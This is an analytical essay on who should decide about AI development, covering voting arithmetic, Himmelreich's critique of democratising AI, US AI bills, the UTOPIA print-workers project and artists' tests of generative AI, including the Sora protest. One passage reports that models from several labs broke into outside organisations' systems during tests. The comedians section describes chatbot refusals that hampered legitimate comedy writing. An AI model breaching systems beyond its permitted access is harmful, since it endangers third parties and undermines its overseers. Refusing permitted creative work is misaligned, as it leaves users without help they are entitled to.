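Suppose that publication would be a mistake, and that each of *n* people independently has a 5% chance of going ahead. The chance that they all hold back is 0.95^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 23% for five people and about 64% for twenty.

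These figures seem to favour a small circle, but they depend on a rule that lets anyone act alone. Suppose the same five people must take a majority vote and accept the result. They now publish wrongly only if at least three of them err at once:

- exactly three err: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113
- exactly four err: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.00003
- all five err: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12%, or roughly one in 860. Five people voting are therefore more than 40 times less likely to make the mistake than one person deciding alone, and nearly 200 times less likely than five people who can each act independently. The curse is an argument for joint decisions, but it gives no reason to prefer a single company to a larger body that votes, provided the members keep the secret and abide by the result.

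Voting reduces errors when each voter is usually right and increases them when each is usually wrong. If judges with less training were each wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five would err about 6% of the time and a majority of seven about 3%, so seven of them would do better than one expert with a 5% error rate. But if each judge were wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five would be wrong about 68% of the time. Experience with citizens' panels can help show whether people without technical training can judge questions about AI well enough.

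Independence matters as much as skill. If a shared blind spot misleads all five judges in 2% of cases, their vote cannot bring the error rate below 2%, however skilled they are. Labs recruit from the same universities and from one another, and they face similar commercial pressure. A fifth judge from a different background may improve the decision more than a fifth engineer would, even if the engineer knows more.

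Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If every member of a group can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides. Five people who each have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking something useful will block it about 23% of the time. This is a problem for any plan to give artists, unions and residents each a veto over the same model. A single joint vote would avoid it, though a group with a small share of the votes might reasonably feel it had lost its protection.

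The curse also limits what two labs can achieve by withholding their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in encryption separately, which suggests that a third developer could too. That developer would not have joined the consultations with the American government, and nothing would oblige it to follow the same policy.

### Himmelreich's objections to democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers five objections to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

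Himmelreich's first objection is that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because governing AI does not raise the demand for legitimacy that public participation is supposed to meet. The usual contrast would be between a firm that sells people a chatbot and a government, which owes them a vote because it can tax and imprison them. Second, he considers participation redundant, since it overlaps with institutions that already govern technology. Third, it takes a lot of resources, which he argues leads to injustices of its own. A parent with two jobs, for instance, has fewer free evenings for a consultation than a retired lawyer does. Fourth, he calls participation morally myopic, meaning that a process centred on popular involvement will overlook some moral problems and create others. Fifth, he thinks it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

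The events of 2026 give these objections mixed support. The legitimacy objection works for a chatbot that people can ignore, but less well for a decision nobody can opt out of, such as one about the encryption that protects almost everyone's bank account. The redundancy objection assumes that existing institutions are doing the job. State attorneys general did supervise OpenAI's restructuring, but Congress had still not passed any of the bills that would let a federal regulator block a dangerous model. The resources objection is harder to answer, especially if every lab consulted the same overstretched groups about every product.

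Ting-an Lin gives a partial reply in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024). Lin considers separately whether democratising the use, development and governance of AI could reduce the injustices that AI systems cause. Lin thinks some versions could, while others would help little or might even entrench unjust hierarchies. If so, Himmelreich's fifth objection applies to some forms of participation but not others, depending on how the process distributes power. Lin writes about injustice, so the objections about legitimacy and redundancy still need a separate answer.

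A defender of the labs can use Himmelreich's doubts about participation, but he does not conclude that companies should govern themselves. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which would move power from the labs to public officials.

### How well the experts did

The labs' record on containing their own models was poor in 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests run by some of the most skilled people in the field. Anthropic admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that in several of its cases, staff had told a model it was in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the real internet.

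These accidents weaken the argument from competence in two ways. First, someone can be very good at training models and careless about network security, which is a separate trade. An outside inspector might have noticed an open connection without knowing much about AI. Second, when four labs have the same kind of accident within a few months, their errors are probably not independent, so the 0.12% from the majority vote would not apply to a committee drawn only from those labs. The organisations whose systems the models entered had also carried part of the risk without anyone asking them.

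*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) disputes the idea that caution requires less research. Goldwasser welcomes coordination between labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and accepts that they must handle dangerous discoveries carefully. But she separates caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. She argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of labs, so a pause may only give an adversary time to find the same weakness first. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.

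OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement, and she does support them in opposing a pause, but her reasons also weigh against keeping methods secret. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open inquiry, independent review and attempts by outsiders to break each system. A lab that keeps its methods secret prevents outsiders from testing them. Secrecy may be right for some months while banks and governments replace weak systems, but the companies gave no date for publishing, so the public cannot tell whether the delay is careful or indefinite. As a modest remedy, Eurasia Review suggests that independent review groups regularly publish short, dated assessments of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do.

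Anthropic's delay may have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated in December that the six-week delay would put them off by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of its length. The effect is presumably small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model and leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves during the delay. The delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing, for example if staff used the time to close a serious security hole.

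Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's safety standards are anywhere near high enough, and argues that the company encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. Their disagreement depends on facts about rival labs that neither can fully know, and on how much risk is acceptable, which technical knowledge alone cannot settle.

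The pace of AI is a collective problem, because the fastest developer sets it. If each of five labs has an 80% chance of pausing when it should, and they decide independently, all five will pause only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Amodei has asked governments to let labs in democratic countries coordinate on safety, with limited exemptions from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". Such agreements would make a pause more effective, but they would also give a few companies joint control over how fast the technology develops, which would not reassure people who fear that a small group could use AI to seize power.

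### Elected government as a third option

A legislature could bind every lab at once and would answer to voters. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of them yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

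| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

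Amodei's own proposals overlap with these to a surprising degree. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators with "employee-like access" to the labs, and a power to block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. He would also legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. These proposals suggest that he doesn't think experts inside the labs are sufficient, though they would also bind his competitors, and a company that has already slowed down benefits when the others have to do the same.

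Speed remains a difficulty, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the rate METR measured at Anthropic held, a lab would make about as much progress in that time as it would have made in three years at its earlier pace. But a regulator can act much faster once it has its powers. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, because it already had the authority and the inspectors. An AI regulator with similar powers could not respond within 30 minutes of an alarm, but it could decide whether a lab should restart after eleven days.

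The government also has interests of its own. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it may gain from a weakness that the public would want repaired. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, OpenAI Vow To Speed Up Encryption Shift On Cyber Risk* reports the response to the labs' joint statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who runs President Trump's AI task force. He called the labs' cooperation with the government essential to America's "commercial leadership and our national security". Those are legitimate aims for an American official, but a bank customer in Kenya relies on much of the same encryption and cannot vote in American elections.

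Giving elected government control would also leave much of the dispute about practitioners unresolved. The main powers in the three bills concern testing, release and, in one case, pace. An illustrator who objects to the use of pictures as training data would get little from a regulator that looks for dangerous capabilities. On safety, much would depend on whom the government appointed. If its evaluators all came from the labs they inspect, they would bring valuable knowledge but probably share the labs' blind spots. They would be more likely to notice what the labs had missed if the team also included network engineers, cryptographers and people from the hospitals and banks that a failure would harm.

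## Nordic print workers and the case for craft knowledge

The idea that people who do a job notice things engineers miss is much older than today's AI models. Between 1981 and 1985, Nordic printing unions and university researchers tested it in UTOPIA, a project that designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. The project became a standard example of participatory design, in which designers develop a tool together with the people who will use it.

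### What computers did to the print trades

Page make-up is the job of fitting articles, headlines and pictures onto a newspaper page. Before computers, an assistant editor sketched each page and a graphic worker, a skilled worker in the printing trades, settled the exact layout. According to Andersen, in *UTOPIA and the Metainterface*, new equipment let assistant editors place text and pictures themselves, and many graphic workers were left in jobs that no longer used their expertise. Göransdotter (2024) explains that employers also saw a chance to hire unskilled people for the work.

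In the United States and Britain this led to open conflict. Pressmen at the Washington Post smashed the new presses in 1975. Ten years later, Rupert Murdoch had a British plant that could print newspapers without skilled workers, and 5,000 demonstrators tried to storm it.

Swedish unions had more legal power. From January 1977, the Joint Regulation Act required employers to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production, and to show the union the documents they relied on. If the two sides could not agree, the employer still decided. The unions' power was therefore advisory, although they had better information than most people who are consulted.

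### Lessons from a locomotive workshop

Earlier union projects had shown that participation alone could give workers little influence. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union commissioned research on computer systems, but its members could not apply the findings in their factories. Local unions then chose the problems themselves, and the researchers helped to investigate them. The project led to a national agreement in 1975 that required managers to explain new computer systems in plain language before putting their decisions into effect.

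Ehn, who worked on the Swedish project DEMOS and later led UTOPIA, describes a harder case from DEMOS in *Scandinavian Design*. In 1974 the Swedish State Railways announced a planning system called ISA-KLAR for its engine repair shop in Örebro. Project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed the workers and divided their jobs into tiny steps, such as fetching two tools, crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. The computer would then set the order, timing and tools for every step.

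After two years the union turned to the DEMOS researchers, at first only to check the timings. Together they concluded that the system's threat to the workers' skills mattered much more. The union set up its own group of 14 members, which found that management's project groups discussed technical details, while the basic question of how the shop would plan its work in future was never on the agenda.

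The union demanded a halt until both sides had agreed how to design and use the system, and management officially accepted this demand. New planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, then drew up an alternative. They proposed that every worker learn the whole job, from dismantling to final installation, and that teams plan their own work. The repair workers did most of the designing, and a technical specialist who checked the result made only minor changes.

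Ehn and his colleagues concluded that a union had to build its own knowledge, separately from management, before it could negotiate well. They also found that the available technology left little room for choice. A union bargaining over a finished system could influence training and some of the organisation of work, but had much less influence over the skills the system required. UTOPIA's founders therefore decided to design new technology themselves.

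### How typesetters designed with cardboard

About fifteen people took part in UTOPIA. Five came from the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and the rest were mostly computer scientists and social scientists. Lundin (2011) writes in *Designing Democracy* that the unions behind them represented about 120,000 skilled workers in five countries.

They began with what they called mutual learning. The researchers studied how graphic workers made up a page, and the workers studied what computers could do. Together they visited research laboratories, suppliers, and newspapers with different generations of equipment.

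The researchers then tried, with poor results, to write down what a new system should do, using interviews and diagrams of how information moved through a newspaper. A typesetter could explain that you lift the body text with a knife, place it at the bottom of its area and adjust it to a line, but a designer who heard this still did not know how to handle the knife or recognise a good page.

From 1982 the team built mock-ups instead. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, lists wooden computer mice, paper menus and colour slides that imitated a screen. One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". Such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typesetters had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used with lead type, so they could discuss where the printer should stand and what they would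 do with it.

A typesetter could now sit down at the pretend workstation and make up a page. As he worked, he could say that the screen had to be large enough to show a full spread, and show what he meant by cropping a picture. He could also demonstrate that he could produce a balanced page with one version of the tool but not with another. The researchers explained the technical limits, for example that a display larger than 22 inches with more than 2,000 by 2,000 pixels would be very expensive. The team also used a box of waxed cards to try out different ways of dividing the work among staff.

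In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which set out what workers should demand of new equipment and of how employers organised work around it. Unions used them in bargaining. The specifications were based on what the team called the tool perspective, the idea that a computer should extend the tools and materials of a trade and leave the skilled worker in charge. ISA-KLAR had done the opposite by determining the worker's next step.

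### What reached the newspapers

Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher and computer supplier, was developing a text and image system called TIPS, and UTOPIA wrote requirements for it. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet piloted the image-processing part in real production, and several other sites tested the system. Before the final version was ready, Liber ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company mainly interested in image processing. Ehn and Badham admit in *Participatory Design and the Collective Designer* (2002) that UTOPIA's technology "never really made it to the market".

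Ehn blames the product's failure on the lack of money and technical competence in small countries, not on the method. This is plausible, since a well-designed product can fail for financial reasons. But he concedes that ordinary companies do not pay skilled workers, union staff and scientists to design tools together for years. Lundin notes that UTOPIA's backers were unusual. They included government agencies, a state-owned supplier, a Social Democratic newspaper and a Danish paper owned by its staff. The graphic workers shared the decisions within the project, but other newspaper owners had no obligation to buy the result.

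Journalists and graphic workers disagreed about who should do the new page work, and Ehn thought this lack of cooperation between unions might do more to defeat the project's aims than the owners or suppliers would.

UTOPIA had more success in spreading knowledge. About 50,000 union members received its final newsletter, and Bødker and colleagues believe that graphic workers came to understand the new technology at least as well as their employers did. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation considerably more than those in English-speaking countries had. UTOPIA may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because Sweden's labour laws and strong unions predated the project.

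By 2000, most developers at least claimed to use early prototypes and involve users early. Ehn and Badham regret that companies adopted these techniques without the workplace democracy, so users could comment on a design but had no say in the decision.

Another Swedish labour organisation, the white-collar union confederation TCO, had more influence on the market by changing what buyers asked for. It created a certificate for computer equipment and got user organisations to support it, which made certification a selling point. According to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people worldwide had certified equipment by 2000, and most did not know that a union was behind the certificate. TCO did not have to build a computer or find a friendly manufacturer, but a certificate can only cover qualities that someone can specify and test.

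### The argument from tacit knowledge

Ehn turned to philosophy to explain why the mock-ups had succeeded where interviews failed. Ludwig Wittgenstein had observed that someone can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to put it into words, whereas anyone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher of tacit knowledge, described people using microscopes, chemistry, mathematics and electronics to try to reproduce the kind of violin that the half-literate Stradivari had made routinely.

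The case for involving practitioners can be set out in steps:

1. Skilled work depends partly on knowledge that its holders cannot fully put into words.
2. Developers therefore cannot get all of it by asking.
3. Some of it appears when practitioners try to do their work with a prototype.
4. What developers learn this way can improve the tool only if they can still change the design.
5. So practitioners should work with prototypes while the design is still open.

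UTOPIA supports the claims about interviews and prototypes, but the evidence comes from the people who ran the project, and they had no comparison team designing the same tools from interviews alone. Designers could also acquire tacit knowledge in other ways, such as spending a year as an apprentice typesetter, and Ehn wanted them to take part in the users' work. This would be slow, but because it is possible, the argument shows that having practitioners present is very useful, not that it is strictly necessary.

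A company could accept all of this and still make every decision itself, so Örebro matters as much to the argument as the cardboard printer. Union representatives sat in the project groups there for two years, but the workers' knowledge of how to organise repairs affected the plans only after the union demanded a halt. That knowledge went unused while someone else controlled the agenda, which is the strongest reason to give practitioners some power over decisions as well as a hearing.

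### Makers and critics

Philip Agre came to a related view from inside AI research. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s, he noticed that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "thinking" or "learning" and then used the names to support philosophical claims. Renaming a function from "learn" to "f17" makes no difference to how the compiled program runs. Agre called for a critical technical practice, in which AI builders would study the questions about human thought that they claimed to be answering. He also thought philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they helped to build it.

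In *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, Blackwell (2025) argues that the divide between makers and critics is deeper than the one the novelist C. P. Snow made famous at Cambridge, between scientists and literary intellectuals. He thinks it runs through the arts and the sciences alike. Blackwell, who worked as an AI engineer before he became a professor of interdisciplinary design there, regards AI itself as a craft, with practices that people developed in particular places.

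Blackwell's evidence is mainly his own career, but his distinction between maker and critic is useful here. An ethics committee that reads a report on a finished model can only criticise, whereas a typesetter at a mock-up made a page and criticised the tool at the same time, and the designers could alter the tool the same week. Blackwell doubts that one person can often be both maker and critic in a field that moves as fast as AI. If he is right, developers need to work alongside people from other trades, as UTOPIA's researchers did, and not just take a course in philosophy.

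### The Aarhus principles for AI

Nearly fifty researchers, most of them at Aarhus University and one of them Susanne Bødker from the UTOPIA team, applied this tradition to AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, take five principles from participatory design:

| Principle | What it means for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Mutual learning | Users and designers teach each other about the work and about how AI systems adapt |
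| Future alternatives | Participants explore several possible systems and treat none as inevitable |
| Artifact ecologies | Designers study the tools and habits that the system will join |
| Empowerment and mediation | The system strengthens groups as well as individuals, and serves as an instrument for their work |
| Emancipatory practices and democracy | Participants deal openly with conflicting interests and unequal power |

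They apply these to four design challenges. *Specialisation* means adapting a general model to a task. Developers do this through examples and feedback instead of explicit rules, so outsiders find the result hard to predict or contest. *Multimodality and distributed ecosystems* refers to text, images, sound and sensor readings passing through many devices, which makes it hard for people to know what they have consented to. *Emergent behaviour* covers outputs that designers did not expect and that can vary for the same input, so users have to keep deciding what is acceptable. *Human augmentation* concerns how much of a job to hand over to the system.

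One of their cases concerns quality inspectors at the toymaker LEGO, who measure parts to detect production errors. Researchers visited the workplace, held workshops and learned that many mistakes involved parts that look almost the same from two sides. They demonstrated special glasses, projectors and screens that could guide the inspectors. The inspectors rejected the glasses, and after further experiments the team chose a display built into the table top. When an inspector puts a part on the table, a camera and an image-recognition model identify the part and its orientation, and arrows show where to measure. With the display, inspectors had less need to consult manuals and supervisors.

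The inspectors helped define the problem and design the display, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the case has no deep democratic element and that nobody evaluated the system over a long period. They also apply their approach mainly to systems built on foundation models, because they consider training these models too expensive for any community to take part in.

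### Does the argument still hold?

Machine learning gives developers another way to obtain tacit knowledge. Polanyi held that action embodies practical wisdom better than rules do, and a model can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. A developer could train a model on a million newspaper pages to capture much of what typesetters know about layout, then pay typesetters to choose the better of two pages and train the model further on their choices. The LEGO model distinguishes parts so alike that, according to Elmqvist and colleagues, workers would never learn to tell them apart. The researchers trained it largely on artificial images made from design drawings, not on the inspectors' skill.

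This weakens the argument considerably, but examples of past work do not show how people will work with a tool that does not exist yet. An archive of newspapers would not have shown that typesetters needed to see a full spread on the screen, nor would a collection of LEGO images have shown that inspectors would refuse the glasses. Somebody had to try the tool, or at least a cardboard version of it. That knowledge matters less if the new system does the whole job and no typesetter sits at the screen. Ehn accepts that a focus on traditional skill can hinder revolutionary designs, although he thinks such designs are rare.

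Practitioners may also say they are defending quality when they are defending their jobs. Göransdotter argues that UTOPIA's strategy of designing for experts effectively kept unskilled workers out of the trade. A young person without an apprenticeship might have preferred the simple tools that the employers wanted. Andersen reports that trained designers thought the product of Murdoch's plant looked low in quality, but they had an interest in judging it that way. The owners also had an interest, since they could expect to pay lower wages with simpler tools. A fair test would have readers judge pages made with both kinds of tool, without knowing which was which, and would also compare costs.

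Sometimes the two interests coincide. A 1988 report found that the Örebro repair shop had a new managing director whose view of efficient organisation largely matched the union's. In other cases, practitioners may prefer what they know. A weather company in the Aarhus study gave farmers local forecasts as probabilities, which were more accurate than the sharp-edged maps they were used to but looked less trustworthy. The company settled on a design between the two. It could learn from the farmers' reaction how to present a forecast, but not which forecast was better.

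Finally, someone can know a trade thoroughly and still know little about the risks of a general AI system. A cardboard mock-up can only show behaviour its designers expect. That is enough for a page make-up tool, because its designers decide exactly what it will do, but a general AI system can behave in ways its designers don't expect, so practitioners have to try the real model many times. If the model makes a serious error on one page in 1,000, a typesetter who makes up 50 pages has only about a 5% chance of seeing the error (1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049), and would need to make up about 3,000 pages for a 95% chance. Sessions like UTOPIA's are therefore poor at finding rare faults, though they are good at finding those that get in the way of everyday work.

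Print workers are less likely to uncover a danger outside their trade. A model that lays out pages beautifully could also be able to break into computer networks, and using it for page make-up would not reveal that. Craft knowledge therefore gives practitioners a strong claim to share in decisions about what a tool in their field is for, how it behaves there and when an employer should use it, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a general model is safe to release.

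## What artists found when they tested AI tools

The typesetters in UTOPIA tried out cardboard tools while the researchers could still change the design. Artists who test generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video) usually get a model that its developer has already trained. Several studies of artists working with such models help show what artists notice that developers miss, and whether developers then change anything.

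### Comedians and the chatbots of 2023

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Love and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers at Google DeepMind, describes workshops with twenty professional comedians. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. All performed live and already used AI in their work. Each received £300 for three hours, which included about 45 minutes of writing comedy with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, several questionnaires and a group discussion.

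The comedians rated the chatbots on the Creativity Support Index, which combines scores for qualities such as enjoyment, expressiveness and whether the results were worth the effort. The chatbots averaged 54.6 on a scale where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre. The average rose from 50 in August to 60 in December, when participants could choose newer models. But each group had ten people and their scores varied widely, so the rise needed to be about 17 points to be statistically significant.

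Many of the comedians found the chatbots useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but had to supply the jokes themselves. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

They also ran into the filters that developers add to stop models producing harmful text. A chatbot refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women, citing respect and inclusion, but produced one from the perspective of a white man. A chatbot stopped helping a comedian who writes dark material, apparently because the jokes had triggered a safeguard against suicide. Another comedian switched to Indian languages and still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Many participants complained that moderation made the chatbots less useful to minorities who wanted to write about their own lives.

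Mirowski and colleagues had predicted much of this before the workshops. They expected complaints about stereotypes, bland language, censorship and missing context, partly because two of them had performed comedy with AI since 2016. The comedians mainly added specific cases and explained why they mattered. A developer who counts a refused monologue as a success for safety might not see, as a comedian can, that refusals affect some performers more than others.

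The comedians were less able to judge what the filters prevent. A public chatbot cannot reliably tell a comedian from a harasser, and the safeguard that ruined a dark joke may help a user who really is in danger. Their evidence therefore supports letting performers adjust some filters, as one of them asked, more than it supports removing filters for everyone.

The researchers suggested that communities of artists adapt models to their own norms and decide how to moderate the results. They reported no change to ChatGPT or Bard. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that received the mediocre score, but someone still has to decide what newer models should refuse.

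Other groups of artists may have had more effect. In *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds* (2025), Mirowski and Qadri write that they designed Dramatron, a script-writing tool, through repeated exchanges with writers. They say a study of it with playwrights and screenwriters informed later tools, and that colleagues shaped Google's Lyria music tools to the needs of the musicians who used them. These are the clearest reports of artists influencing Google's tools, but Mirowski and Qadri do not name any feature that changed.

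### Artists and curators of the Persian Gulf

Google researchers also ran a test that included critics. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024), three artists with ties to the Persian Gulf region worked with a museum curator, an art historian and an architectural historian. The researchers recruited all six through professional networks. According to *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (2025), the project lasted eight weeks. The group held one workshop before the artists began and another after they finished. In between, the artists used any image generators they liked, kept logs of their methods and discussed their work with the critics.

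One artist wanted to put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into pictures of traditional carpets and ceramics. The results looked convincing, as if somebody had woven the graffiti into the carpet, but the writing was gibberish.

Developers already knew that the image generators of the time were bad at lettering. The curator, however, recognised the fault from nineteenth-century European paintings of the Middle East, in which artists had filled carpets with similar squiggles. The group saw the error as a repeat of an old habit of treating another culture's writing as decoration. The artist considered using the gibberish deliberately to subvert that habit. An automatic spelling check would have found the error but not what it meant to people who knew the region's art. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that outsiders notice things developers miss. Because it came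 from a curator, it also suggests that developers who consult only artists will still miss some of them.

Another artist built a character from three models of Iranian women. One used Instagram photographs, another an archive of photographs from the Qajar dynasty, which ruled until 1925, and the last traditional paintings. The work led to a proposal for a shared library of training images that anyone could extend or correct, much like Wikipedia. A third artist and the art historian disagreed with open access and imagined a library that only certain people could use. The historian thought it might be fine for Iran to keep some secrets from AI.

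A developer could not have followed both proposals with the same collection of images. Asking artists what they want can produce incompatible answers, and somebody then has to choose between them. The participants controlled their own artworks, and some became co-authors of the paper, but they had no vote on any image generator. They devised workarounds, which the researchers call "hacks". In 2025 Mirowski and Qadri wrote that they still hoped to see AI tools adapted to artists' ways of working.

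### Designers who want to steer the model

Elmqvist and colleagues at Aarhus, who proposed the five principles for participatory AI, held interviews and participatory sessions with 30 professionals in graphic design and music production. The professionals had mostly learned how AI tools behave by trial and error, because developers told them little about how the models worked or what data they were trained on. They said the output often looked competent but missed details that matter in their trade. The tools also fitted poorly with the software they already used and pushed them towards writing prompts and choosing among results.

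The researchers also built a prototype that suggests pictures in response to a design brief, and revised it with professional designers. They then watched pairs of designers use it. The designers welcomed its suggestions early on, when they wanted many different ideas quickly, but consistently preferred to work without them later, when they had to judge and refine a design. This difference between early and late work became clear only when people used the tool, which supports the argument from tacit knowledge that also explained the success of the cardboard mock-ups. The researchers do not list the changes they made to the prototype at the designers' request.

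Peng, Mackay and Koch, three researchers in France, have built tools that show more concretely what it means to design around a creative practice. In *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026), they point out that designers and AI developers mean different things by "variation". To a designer, it is a deliberate change that explores an idea. In an image generator, it is often just the result of starting from different random noise, so the designer gets a new picture without choosing what changed. People who think in pictures also have to translate their ideas into words when they type instructions.

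Each of their three tools gives the designer a different kind of control:

- **DesignPrompt** splits a request into images, colours and descriptive tags. A designer can keep a colour palette fixed while changing everything else, and can edit the written prompt before the model receives it.
- **FusAIn** provides digital pens that a designer loads with a texture, colour or object from an existing picture and then draws with on a canvas.
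- **DesignTrace** keeps a map of earlier versions, so that a designer can return to one, branch off in a new direction and see how the work has drifted from the original idea.

Knowledge of how designers work affected the basic form of these tools, not just their settings. But Peng and colleagues only argue for this approach and do not measure whether designers produce better work with it than with an ordinary prompt box. Their tools also change only how a person directs a model, not the training data or general abilities its developer gave it.

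### The Sora protest

Research projects like these usually publish participants' complaints, but a company that tests its own product with artists can keep such complaints private. In November 2024, some testers of Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, made theirs public.

OpenAI had given about 300 artists and other testers early access to Sora. On 26 November a group of them let anyone use it through a page on Hugging Face. Elwes (2024) reports in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after three hours, by which time visitors had made 217 videos. The group had shared only the use of the model, and Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that a leak of its code and weights would have done the company far more damage.

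In their open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* (Elwes, Akten and colleagues), the protesters said OpenAI had invited them as early testers, creative partners and "red teamers", people who look for ways to make a model misbehave. They had come to believe their real job was "art washing", helping to persuade the public that Sora was useful to artists. Hundreds of people were finding faults and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a competition would reward a few with a screening of their films. OpenAI also had to approve everything they made with Sora before they could share it.

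The protesters, who did not object to AI as an artistic tool, asked OpenAI to become more open and "artist friendly" and to support the arts beyond publicity events. They wanted companies to listen to artists and pay them fairly. They also urged other artists to use open-source video generators or train models on their own material. In their letter, they did not ask for a vote on Sora's design or release. Elwes also linked the protest to the dispute over training data, asking why OpenAI's property should be off limits if artists' work was not.

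OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool. It said "hundreds of artists" had shaped Sora's development by helping to prioritise new features and safeguards. It added that it had been glad to offer them free access and would continue to support them through grants, events and other programmes.

Some artists valued the arrangement. André Allen Anjos, a musician who had access and did not join the protest, said most of the artists were "excited about being involved", according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at "Unpaid Labor"* (2024). A confidentiality agreement limited what else he could say. Tech.co reports that about 20 people were behind the statement, but nobody knew how many of the other testers supported them, according to C21Media's *Sora testers leak text to video platform in protest*. In *Reply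 to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter* (2024), the artist Tim Boucher criticised the complaint, asking whether the protesters had not understood what they were presumably signing. He argued that software companies routinely rely on users' unpaid work and that early access for artists is obviously part of advertising. But he also wanted companies to pay artists and listen to them, because they bring skills that engineers and mathematicians often lack.

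Boucher's point about consent is reasonable, because an adult can accept free use of an exciting tool in return for some feedback, and many artists would. But consent is a better defence against the charge of exploitation than against the charge of art washing, which depends on whether the artists influenced Sora. OpenAI said they did but named none of the features or safeguards they had influenced. The confidentiality agreement made this harder to check and also prevented satisfied testers like Anjos from giving examples in the company's defence.

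### How to recognise participation washing

Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing" four years before the protest. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives an example of each. People take part as workers when a developer trains a model on their data without consent or payment. A single focus group about users' preferences is consultation. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which a community helps decide whether and how a developer should build a model.

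In the Sora programme, artists both did work and were consulted. An organisation is participation-washing if it presents either of these as a share in its decisions, even when the feedback it receives is useful. According to *Power to the People* (2022), large American companies improved their office products when they took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s, but the people who took part were very unlikely to gain any power.

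Four signs help to separate washing from real influence, and the Sora programme and the comedians' workshops did well on different ones.

| Sign | Sora programme | Comedians' workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Free access, and a film screening for a few | £300 for three hours |
| Timing | Before public release, but with a working model | After the chatbots were on the market |
| Freedom to publish criticism | OpenAI approved what testers shared, and a confidentiality agreement bound at least one of them | Researchers published harsh criticism, without names |
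| Record of what changed | A general statement about features and safeguards | Recommendations, with no reported change |

Pay mainly shows whether the exchange is fair. At the comedians' rate of £100 an hour, 20 hours from each of 300 artists would have cost OpenAI £600,000, about 0.0005% of its valuation by investors. The comedians were scathing despite being paid, which is evidence against the worry that payment buys approval. Payment also doesn't give artists influence, since a developer can pay well for advice and ignore all of it.

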